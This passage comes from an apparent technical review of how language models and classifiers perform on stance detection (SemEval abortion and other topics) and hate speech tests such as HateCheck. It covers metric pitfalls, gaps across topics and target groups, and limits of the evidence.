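| Topic | Training tweets | Test tweets | Test labels: for / against / neutral | Fixed answer | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
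| Legalisation of abortion | 653 | 280 | 46 / 189 / 45 | 40.3 | 57.3 |
| Atheism | 513 | 220 | 32 / 160 / 28 | 42.1 | 61.5 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 395 | 169 | 123 / 11 / 35 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Feminist movement | 664 | 285 | 58 / 183 / 44 | 39.1 | 62.1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 689 | 295 | 45 / 172 / 78 | 36.8 | 57.7 |
| All five (official score) | 2,914 | 1,249 | 304 / 715 / 230 | 65.2 | 67.8 |

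The official score is the average of the F1 for "for" and the F1 for "against", calculated over all 1,249 test tweets together. A baseline that gives the same answer for every tweet on a topic scores about 40 on any single topic, because it never predicts one of the two sides and that side's F1 is zero. When the topics are pooled, its 123 correct "for" answers on climate change raise the F1 for "for" above zero, even though it misses the supporters on every other topic. Its pooled score of 65.2 would have beaten 14 of the 19 teams.

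Pooling also hides poor results on abortion. The winning team came eleventh on that topic, and the team that did best scored 63.3 on it but came eighth overall. Another team scored 62.2 overall but 37.8 on abortion, which is worse than answering "against" every time.

The official score does not include an F1 for neutral tweets, although labelling a neutral tweet "for" or "against" does lower that label's precision. If a system correctly labelled all 235 abortion tweets that take a side but labelled all 45 neutral tweets "against", it would score 94.7. If it labelled the neutral tweets "for" instead, it would score 83.6, because only 46 tweets are actually "for" and the 45 errors would cut that label's precision to about half. A macro-F1 over all three labels would be 63.1 in the first case and 55.7 in the second. A system can therefore get a high official score even if it assigns a stance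 to every neutral tweet.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models in 2023 and 2024

The first comparisons of large language models on these tweets often reported only the pooled result. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, Cruickshank and Ng (2023) tested ten open models with seven kinds of prompt on six datasets. Their best macro-F1 on SemEval was 0.69, no better than their supervised baseline. The same model scored 0.40 when the prompt did not name the target. They also counted any answer without one clear label as neutral, and a pooled score cannot show whether such answers were more common on abortion.

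Gül, Lebret and Aberer (2024) published results by topic in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They compared models given only instructions with models they had fine-tuned on the SemEval training tweets. The scores below use the official formula for each topic separately.

| Model | Feminism | Clinton | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 74.6 | 82.8 | 59.6 |
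| GPT-3.5, prompted with three examples | 75.6 | 82.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 55.0 | 61.5 | 45.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 86.5 | 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 50.7 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 85.0 | 76.0 |

Abortion has the lowest score in every row. With plain prompting, GPT-3.5 scored lower on abortion than a simple program from 2016, which scored 66.4. The competition organisers had trained that program on word and letter sequences.

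Indirect language may explain the 23-point gap between Clinton and abortion for prompted GPT-3.5. According to Mohammad and colleagues, about 65% of the abortion tweets contain none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", while only 30% of the Clinton tweets leave out her name. People often argue about abortion by writing about foetuses, freedom or women's rights. Label balance can't easily explain the gap, because both topics have about 45 supportive tweets and a large majority of opposing ones.

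Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score by 13 points on abortion and by less than one point on Clinton. Some of the gain may come from learning how these judges used the labels, such as when they considered a stance unclear, and that part might not carry over to another dataset. On abortion, three of the four fine-tuned models scored below TPDG, a 2021 system that reached 74.7, although the paper's abstract says that all the tested models surpassed existing benchmarks.

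Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, also found that fine-tuning worked better for measuring stance towards Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Models trained on hand-scored tweets about the same candidate were consistently more accurate than prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, especially on tweets that mentioned both men.

### Results from 2026

*MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent abortion scores, for five models that anyone can download. With a plain prompt and no examples, the models' macro-F1 on abortion ranged from 57 to 71. This measure gives neutral tweets equal weight, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Gül and colleagues. The table shows the models' averages on SemEval and on three other sets of tweets about contested topics.

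| Model | SemEval, five topics | Gun control | COVID-19 measures | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 55.4 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.8 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.5 | 54.9 | 66.5 | 60.2 |

A good result on one dataset does not reliably predict a good result on another. Gemma comes second on SemEval but last on vaccines. Llama leads by almost eight points on SemEval but trails both GPT-OSS and Mistral on gun control. Scores also depend on the prompt. When Sabbaghan and colleagues had Gemma revise its own instructions based on its errors on labelled examples, its vaccine score rose from 37.8 to 66.0.

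These five models date from 2024 and 2025. There appears to be no published abortion score for GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or any newer leading model. Papers that propose new methods often test them on old models. *Induce, Align, Predict* (2025), for example, covers abortion but uses GPT-3.5 by default. Yet researchers already use recent models for this task, as in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to sort another chatbot's claims about abortion into "for", "against" and "neutral". Without a published score, a deployer who wants to do the same would have to label its own sample to measure accuracy.

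The leading models do have recent scores on stance detection in general. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with two smaller general models and with Jev, a cheap specialised model from TypeSafe AI that picks an answer from a fixed list. The models were tested on 3,006 English examples from VAST, a dataset covering hundreds of targets, and 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, where they had to label the last message. Some of the Chinese targets are noun phrases and others are full claims. The scores below are macro-F1 over all three labels, and the last column gives the number of Chinese messages for which a model confused "for" with "against".

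| Model | English texts | Chinese, all | Chinese, noun phrases | Chinese, claims | Opposite-side errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 101 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 48.6 | 462 |

On the English texts, Jev matched GPT-5.6 at about a fiftieth of the cost ($0.07 against $3.90). On the Chinese conversations, it trailed GPT-5.6 by about 15 points on both noun phrases and claims. A buyer who saw only the English result would not expect this gap. The two datasets differ in both language and format, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Conversation length alone doesn't explain it, since the gap was widest in conversations of two messages.

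All five models scored 6 to 12 points lower on claims than on noun phrases. Stance on a claim such as "nuclear power is safer than coal" is harder to classify than stance on "nuclear power", because a writer can like nuclear power and still reject the comparison. SemEval has one target of this kind, "climate change is a real concern", and *MSME* (2025) raised the score on it from 65.5 to 74.9 with a method that includes a step for spelling out what each label means for the target. The Chinese result is less certain than the size of the gap suggests, because it rests on 45 targets in total and the claims concern different subjects from the noun phrases, which may explain some of the gap.

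Opposite-side errors matter most to anyone counting opinions. Labeling a supporter as neutral changes one side's lead over the other by one, but labeling a supporter as an opponent changes it by two. Jev made opposite-side errors on 14% of the Chinese messages and GPT-5.6 on 1.4%, a much larger difference than their macro-F1 scores suggest.

Li and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in all four general models and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts per request, so its scores may understate what it can do. They break the results down by label, type of target and length of conversation, but not by topic.

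### Which texts make models fail

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, offer an explanation for why some topics are harder than others. Their index measures how much a reader has to infer to get from a text to a stance. A language model rates seven features of the text from 0 to 4:

- how far the target is from being named
- how far the text strays from the target
- how indirectly the author expresses the stance
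- how much background knowledge the reader needs
- how much the reader needs the surrounding conversation
- how debatable the correct label is
- how far the emotional tone differs from the stance

The index is 0.65 × (average rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4), so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, the invented post "I'm furious that my sister had to go abroad to end her pregnancy" might get the ratings 3, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1 and 3. The average is then 1.86 and the index is 0.56.

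On SemEval and VAST texts that take a side, accuracy was 76% for texts with a difficulty index below 0.45, 61% for those between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32% for those above 0.70. GPT-4o-mini tended to answer "against" too often on easier texts, but on the hardest ones it mostly answered "neutral", even when the author had a clear position. It labeled 68 of the 87 opposing SemEval tweets in the hardest group as neutral. The stronger GPT-4o did far better on texts of medium difficulty but answered "neutral" even more often than GPT-4o-mini on hard ones.

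Accuracy depended more on whether the text named its target than on any other single feature. On SemEval, accuracy was 91% when the target was explicit and 61% when it was entirely implicit. Since most of the abortion tweets never mention abortion, a model with this weakness would miss many opinions on the subject. It would also distort the balance between the two sides if one tends to argue more indirectly.

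A plain prompt was 58.3% accurate on the 187 hardest SemEval tweets, and no alternative prompt was more accurate. Adding worked examples or staging a debate between several copies of the model lowered accuracy to 47.1%. Some prompts made the model more willing to infer a stance and others made it more cautious, so they reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

The index describes groups of texts better than it predicts individual mistakes. Its correlation with correctness is −0.95 across groups of texts but only −0.24 across single texts, where it accounts for about 6% of the variation. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings and was also one of the models tested. Two other models gave similar ratings, but no humans checked them. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of SemEval results covers at least 1,667 tweets, while its stated test set has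 1,249.

Niu and Zhang tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues' Chinese results suggest that newer models have mostly stopped confusing the two sides but still misapply the neutral label. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors, and in 620 of them it either chose neutral wrongly or missed it when it was correct.

### Why unfamiliar topics scored higher in StanceEval 2026

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on Arabic tweets in which systems scored higher on topics unrelated to their training data than on a related one, which seems counterintuitive. Teams received labelled tweets on COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. One track tested the systems on women driving, which is closely related to women's empowerment. The other tested them on electric cars and a three-term school year, which are unrelated to any of the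 training topics. The best score was 89.9 on the related topic and 94.0 on the unrelated ones, and the averages over all ranked teams were 78.8 and 86.1.

The scoring rule comes from SemEval, and label balance again affects the scores. Tweets about women driving are 45% for and 45% against, while 70% of those about the school year are against. A program that gave one fixed answer per topic would score about 31 on women driving. If the organisers pooled the tweets from these two unrelated topics, as SemEval did, the same program would score about 60. The advantage from pooling shrinks for systems that classify the tweets accurately, so it probably explains only part of the gap at the top.

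Albalawi and colleagues also cite the content of the tweets as an explanation. Tweets about women driving often used sarcasm, religious argument or conditional support, while those about electric cars discussed topics such as batteries and charging stations. They warn that the two tracks are not a controlled comparison. The leading teams also relied mostly on general language models, which need few or no training tweets, so a related training topic gave them little advantage. The result is good evidence that topics differ in difficulty, but it doesn't show that systems transfer better to unrelated topics.

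The winning entry on women driving combined the votes of six language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude models, and is the closest to a current result on a single contested social issue. Its score of 89.9 is the average F1 for "for" and "against" only. Its macro-F1 over all three labels was 66.5, which implies an F1 of about 20 on neutral tweets. There were only 34 neutral tweets, but the organisers report that systems in both tracks made the same error of assigning a side to news headlines and factual reports.

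The top scores are probably somewhat higher than a platform would get when labelling new posts, because two teams used information that a platform would not have. The team that won on the topic of women driving used the public leaderboard to work out which errors its system was making, then adjusted the system. Another team matched its predictions to the published totals for each label.

### Old tweets in the training data

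The SemEval tweets and their labels have been online since 2016, so language models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorized the labels would score higher on the benchmark than on new posts. Cruickshank and Ng mention this concern about earlier ChatGPT results.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether memorisation raises accuracy, using nine models and six datasets of toxic language. They gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. Models that reproduced the texts better were not more accurate at labelling them. This is mildly reassuring, but the study didn't cover stance detection, and a model could have memorised a label without being able to reproduce the text. Memorised answers would raise scores, so they can't explain the low ones on abortion.

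The tweets predate the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion, so a model that classifies them correctly may still misclassify the arguments people have made since.

### Whether errors favour one political side

Few studies measure whether models misread one side of a political dispute more often than the other. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found relatively large stance biases on abortion, feminism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. It measures bias as a standard deviation, which shows how uneven the results are but not which side they favour.

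Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested the direction of political bias by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences. They asked seven models, in six languages, to classify the sentiment towards the person named. An impartial model would give the same answer when only the name in a sentence changed. The models were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. The abstract doesn't report an overall effect size. The design is well controlled, but it measures sentiment towards politicians, and a model with this bias could still classify stances on both sides of the abortion debate equally well.

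There is less evidence on other labelling tasks. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 rated the political bias of news sources as slightly further left than humans did.

Stance benchmarks can show a preference for one label, which is easy to mistake for a political lean. On the English texts of Li and colleagues, all five models had an F1 score 4 to 8 points lower for "for" than for "against". This gap isn't clear evidence of a political lean, because "for" can be the progressive answer on one topic and the conservative answer on another, and F1 also depends on how common each label is. In SemEval, "against" is broadly the conservative answer on all five topics, so a model that answers "against" too often will overstate conservative opinion, whether the cause is a political lean or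 a tendency to read angry tweets as opposition.

Reversing the target would show whether a model's errors come from a bias toward one label or from a political lean. Mohammad and colleagues point out that a tweet in favour of legal abortion becomes "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. An evaluator could have a model label the same tweets under both targets. Overusing "against" both times would indicate a label bias, while mislabelling tweets from the same side of the debate both times would indicate a political lean.

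The SemEval abortion data include 46 supportive and 189 opposing tweets, too few to compare recall on the two sides precisely. With recall of about 75% on each side, the two recalls must differ by 14 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. To detect a 5-point difference at that level, an evaluator would need about 580 tweets from each side.

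## Controlled tests of hate speech detection by type of statement and target group

Reversing the target of a tweet can reveal a stance classifier's political lean because the text stays the same. Researchers test hate speech detection in a similar way, by changing only the group a sentence attacks or by changing a few words so that a hateful sentence becomes harmless. Most of this work builds on *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences by Paul Röttger and colleagues.

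### How HateCheck works

The researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. From a list of 59 abilities that a hate speech detector might need, they chose 29 and wrote a "functional test" for each, which is a set of short sentences that share one feature and one correct label. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as direct threats or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". A model that relies only on group names and offensive words will fail many of these eleven tests.

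Five trained annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and any others made from the same template. This removed 173 sentences and left 3,728, of which 69% are hateful. The researchers had already excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The labels are therefore much less disputed than those of real posts.

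Most of the sentences come from templates. The template "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" produces seven sentences, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a model flags six of them and misses the seventh, the difference must come from the group's name.

### The first results

The researchers tested four systems, all now outdated. Two were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, one trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial moderation services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on seven of the 29 tests and on the whole set.

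| Type of statement | Sentences | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat (hateful) | 133 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Implicit insult (hateful) | 140 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slur used as an attack (hateful) | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur (harmless) | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
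| Neutral mention of a group (harmless) | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it (harmless) | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All 29 tests | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A program that labeled every sentence hateful would score 68.8% on the whole set, better than three of the four systems. Perspective scored 76.6%. It caught every direct threat but misclassified nearly all sentences such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". SiftNinja rarely flagged anything, so it did well on most harmless sentences but missed 91% of the hateful ones.

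### Types of statement that newer models still misread

Newer models do much better overall, but some still struggle with harmless sentences that contain hateful words. Dragomir's bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (2026), tested two small models from 2024 on the same sentences, with one of seven definitions of hate speech in each prompt. Llama 3 8B was 84% to 86% accurate overall with every definition. But on sentences that quote hate to condemn it, its accuracy ranged from 3% with the most basic definition to 34% with one based on Reddit's policy.

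*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four low-cost models from 2026. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misjudged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Its accuracy of 84% is a large improvement on the earlier models. In some of its errors, the model's explanation mentioned the quotation, but it still flagged the sentence because the quoted words were derogatory.

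*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and had native speakers check the sentences. OpenAI's o3 (2025) had the best F1 scores among models without extra training, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Across all the models, accuracy was lowest on sentences that condemn hate by quoting or mentioning it, and negated hate was also difficult. Training nine open models on labelled social media posts raised scores on condemnations of hate in several languages, though they often remained no better than chance, and made some models worse at recognising implicit insults.

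Local experts used each country's laws to help choose its protected groups, so some versions of the test include older or younger people and people living with HIV. In some languages, even o3 did worse on these two categories than on religion and ethnicity. The English test covers neither, so breaking results down by its seven groups could not reveal this weakness.

### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection. A classifier that flags this use silences members of the group the slur was meant to hurt. *HateCheck* has 81 harmless sentences of this kind, based on five slurs. SiftNinja wrongly flagged every sentence for four of the five slurs. Perspective did so for three, including two slurs for gay men. Each slur appears in only 15 to 19 sentences, so the true accuracy behind a score of zero could be as high as about 20%, which would still be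 very poor.

Accuracy also varied widely among reclaimed slurs. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets scored 39.5% overall on these sentences. It correctly classified 17 of 19 sentences with a slur that Black people have reclaimed and all 15 with a common insult against women, but none of the 47 with the other three slurs, which target LGBTQ+ people. A deployer would need the results for each slur to see this failure, because the average doesn't show it.

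*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) later found the same problem in other models. Every model it compared wrongly flagged most reclaimed uses of slurs. Its results also suggest that an outsider's use of a slur is more acceptable when they clearly don't mean to disparage anyone, for example when objecting to someone else's use of it. A classifier that sees only the text often can't tell whether the writer is an outsider.

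People also find reclaimed slurs hard to recognise in real posts. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts with LGBTQ+ terms and had five people judge whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The dataset has author profiles for only the Italian and Spanish posts, which may explain part of the difference. Because agreement on the English posts was so low, a model's low score on them could reflect unreliable labels as much as a weakness in the model.

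### The same sentence about different groups

In the original *HateCheck* results, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets was 35% accurate on template sentences about women and 69% to 74% accurate on the same sentences about each of the other groups. The other BERT model was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The accuracy of the two commercial services varied much less by group. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group, while SiftNinja was only 23% to 28% accurate.

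*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) examined the numerical scores that some classifiers produce before they assign a label. It compared each sentence's hatefulness score with the median score for its template, using 333 templates without slurs. Every model tended to give higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta, a model trained specifically to reduce bias, had the largest bias. On average, it scored sentences about Black people 34 points above the median on a 100-point scale. The larger of two versions of Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, was less biased than the smaller.

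Jin and colleagues also tried a simple correction that subtracts a model's average bias towards a group from its scores for that group. On a second set of more natural sentences, this raised Perspective's recall for hate against women from 62% to 78%, while precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The correction had almost no effect on Llama Guard because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. It would not work for a chatbot that returns only a label, since there is no score to adjust.

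### Excess errors in four current models

In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the English test sentences to DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. To compare groups, they used the 421 templates that exist for all seven, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group g, they calculated the "within-template excess error":

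Δ(g) = (1/n) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t, h) ]

Here n is the number of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 if it gets it right. The second sum covers the six other groups h. The result is the model's error rate for group g minus its average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates. Wang and Song calculated this difference separately for hateful templates, where an error is a missed hateful sentence, and for harmless ones, where an error is a false alarm.

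If a model misses one hateful template only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts 1/6 from the sum for each other group. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing to any group's sum. The excess error measures how unevenly a model's errors are spread across the groups, so a model that missed every hateful sentence would have an excess of zero for every group.

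The table shows the results for hateful sentences about women and immigrants, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The third column gives the share of hateful templates for which the model's label changed when the group's name was changed.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, all sentences | Label changed with group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
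| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other six groups. If real posts resembled these sentences, a researcher who used Hy4 to count hateful posts would understate hatred of women relative to hatred of most other groups.

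This problem is not visible in balanced accuracy. DeepSeek has the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy and no clear gap. If Hy4 had missed sentences about women no more often than the others, its balanced accuracy would have risen only from 0.959 to about 0.964.

The excess error can also understate a gap when a model has high error rates for two groups. The published figures imply that Hy4 missed about 17 sentences about immigrants, or 5.2%. Its excess for immigrants is only 2.9 points because the comparison includes its high error rate for women. If the comparison included only the other five groups, the gap would be about 4.4 points.

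The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because the 325 templates are not all independent tests. Some are misspelled versions of others, and Hy4 often missed both versions of a sentence. Hy4's gap for women is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but GLM's gap of 1.6 points may not be.

Wang and Song call the uneven treatment of women "structural" because BERT showed a similar weakness in 2021. Their own results don't support such a strong conclusion, since two of their four models have little or no gap. Perspective also treated the seven groups almost equally as early as 2020, so the problem, though common, is not inevitable.

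The results also don't show whether the largest models have this weakness, because Wang and Song tested none of them. All four of their models come from Chinese developers. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 of 0.976 on the same test set implies roughly 75 errors, enough for a gap as large as Hy4's. The templates are public, so an evaluator could check for such a gap with fewer than 3,000 short prompts.

### The reasons the models gave

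Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but called the sentence hate speech against a group when "trans people" replaced "women". Wang and Song looked for this pattern by searching the models' stated reasons for phrases that described the sentence as personal, rejected the idea that it attacked a protected group, or cited the group's protected status.

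In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but recognised the same sentence about other groups as hateful. In 22 of these, it denied the attack on women or treated it as personal, but cited protected status for at least one other group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and neither of the 2 for MiniMax.

The phrase search may exaggerate the contrast slightly. According to the paper's description, "toward a woman" counts as personalising a sentence, but there is no matching phrase for a Muslim or a disabled person. This can't explain the whole pattern, because a similar contrast appeared for immigrants, in 9 of the 15 templates for which Hy4 missed the sentence about immigrants but recognised the same sentence about other groups.

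Language models can also give plausible reasons for a label that have little to do with how they reached it. The prompt lists the label before the reason, so a model that follows this order has already chosen its answer when it writes the explanation. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons only as evidence of the rule a model states. This evidence is still useful to a moderator who sees the explanation next to the label, since the model gives two different rules for the same sentence.

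Some of the models' readings are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's group. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore be less clearly about her sex than the same threat against "that trans person" is about gender identity. Changing only the group's name can change what a sentence implies. Missing "Women are just so sickening" is still an error by Hy4, because the statement plainly attacks women as a group.

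### Adding a definition to the prompt

To see whether telling the models which groups count as protected would reduce the excess for women, Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, and both models still had a clear excess. But the intervals are wide enough that the definition could have reduced each model's excess by as much as about four points.

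The definition, which lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, made Hy4 worse at recognising hate against immigrants. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model missed 13 sentences that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. A deployer that pastes its own policy into a prompt could cause the same problem by leaving out one word, so it should repeat the test for every group whenever it changes the policy.

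Sending low-confidence posts to human reviewers would not close the gap either. The models' confidence was about as high for errors about women as for errors about other groups. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of all its errors.

### False alarms and the mix of test sentences

GLM's apparent unfairness toward harmless sentences about Black people shrank when Wang and Song compared identical wording across groups. Overall, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of these sentences, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. However, 8 of the 13 false alarms for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), or only three or four sentences. Most of the other differences in false alarms also shrank in the matched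 comparison.

A platform running GLM would still wrongly remove more of Black users' posts if they use reclaimed slurs more often than other users, however the model treats the word "Black". The overall false-positive rate better reflects the harm to users, provided the test sentences resemble what they write. The controlled comparison helps a developer find the cause, which here is mainly how the model handles slurs.

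All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced only about three such overlaps. In 24 of these sentences, the abuse targeted an individual or something other than a protected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful, but the models classified them as hate speech. Combining the models' answers by vote would not correct these errors. A platform that bans all personal abuse might prefer the models' classifications, but it would then need a different set of correct labels.

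### Results by target group when the texts differ

The sentences in *HateCheck* average nine words, and each template covers the groups equally. Real posts are often longer, refer to current events or earlier replies, and attack different groups in different ways. A platform therefore can't use an excess error of 8.3 points to estimate how many hateful posts about women it will miss.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on texts from an existing hate speech dataset. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each of the ten target groups had 666 hateful texts, 666 harmless texts and 30 versions of the prompt.

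The table shows three of the models and three of the groups. The false-positive rates are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Target group | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
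| Qwen3-4B | Muslims | 24% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Women | 31% | 22% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | LGBTQ+ people | 52% | 27% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | Muslims | 64% | 46% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Women | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | LGBTQ+ people | 93% | 62% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Muslims | 69% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women | 59% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | LGBTQ+ people | 96% | 67% | 0.74 |

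Qwen3-4B caught 52% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people but only 24% of those about Muslims. The much larger Qwen3-32B caught a larger share of both, but the gap was still 29 points. These differences are far too large to be sampling error.

The models had higher recall for hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people partly because they were more likely to flag any text about them, even a harmless one. Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people but wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. Measured by AUC, all three models were also better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones for LGBTQ+ people than for Muslims or women.

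Unlike the template results, these gaps don't show that the group's name caused the errors. The texts about Muslims may be harder to classify or have less reliable labels than those about LGBTQ+ people. Debevc and colleagues don't present their results as a full fairness audit, and they note that stronger claims would require matched texts.

The researchers mainly study political bias, so they also told the models to adopt political roles, such as an authoritarian left-winger or a libertarian right-winger. These roles could shift the larger models' answers to a political questionnaire by several points on a 20-point scale, but they had only a modest effect on hate speech detection. A model's questionnaire score therefore can't replace testing its hate speech detection on each target group.

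An evaluator could combine the strengths of both designs by taking real posts and changing only the group's name. People would have to check that each edited post still made sense and had the same correct label. Many posts would fail this check because they rely on stereotypes about a particular group. For example, an attack on Muslims that mentions headscarves wouldn't make sense with "disabled people" in place of "Muslims".

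## Human disagreement, definitions and what counts as a correct label

Changing the group's name in a real post works as a test only if people agree on the correct label, and often they don't. A low score on one task or group may arise because people disagree about how to label its posts, or because the model's labels reflect a different definition of hate speech from the labellers', rather than because the model is bad at the task.

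Disagreement and mismatched definitions explain many of the errors that models make on real posts, but not those in controlled tests. The labels in *HateCheck* are hardly disputed, yet Hy4 missed nearly a tenth of the hateful sentences about women. Disagreement is also unlikely to fully explain the low abortion scores, because the SemEval organisers excluded the tweets the judges disagreed on most.

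### How far disagreement lowers a score

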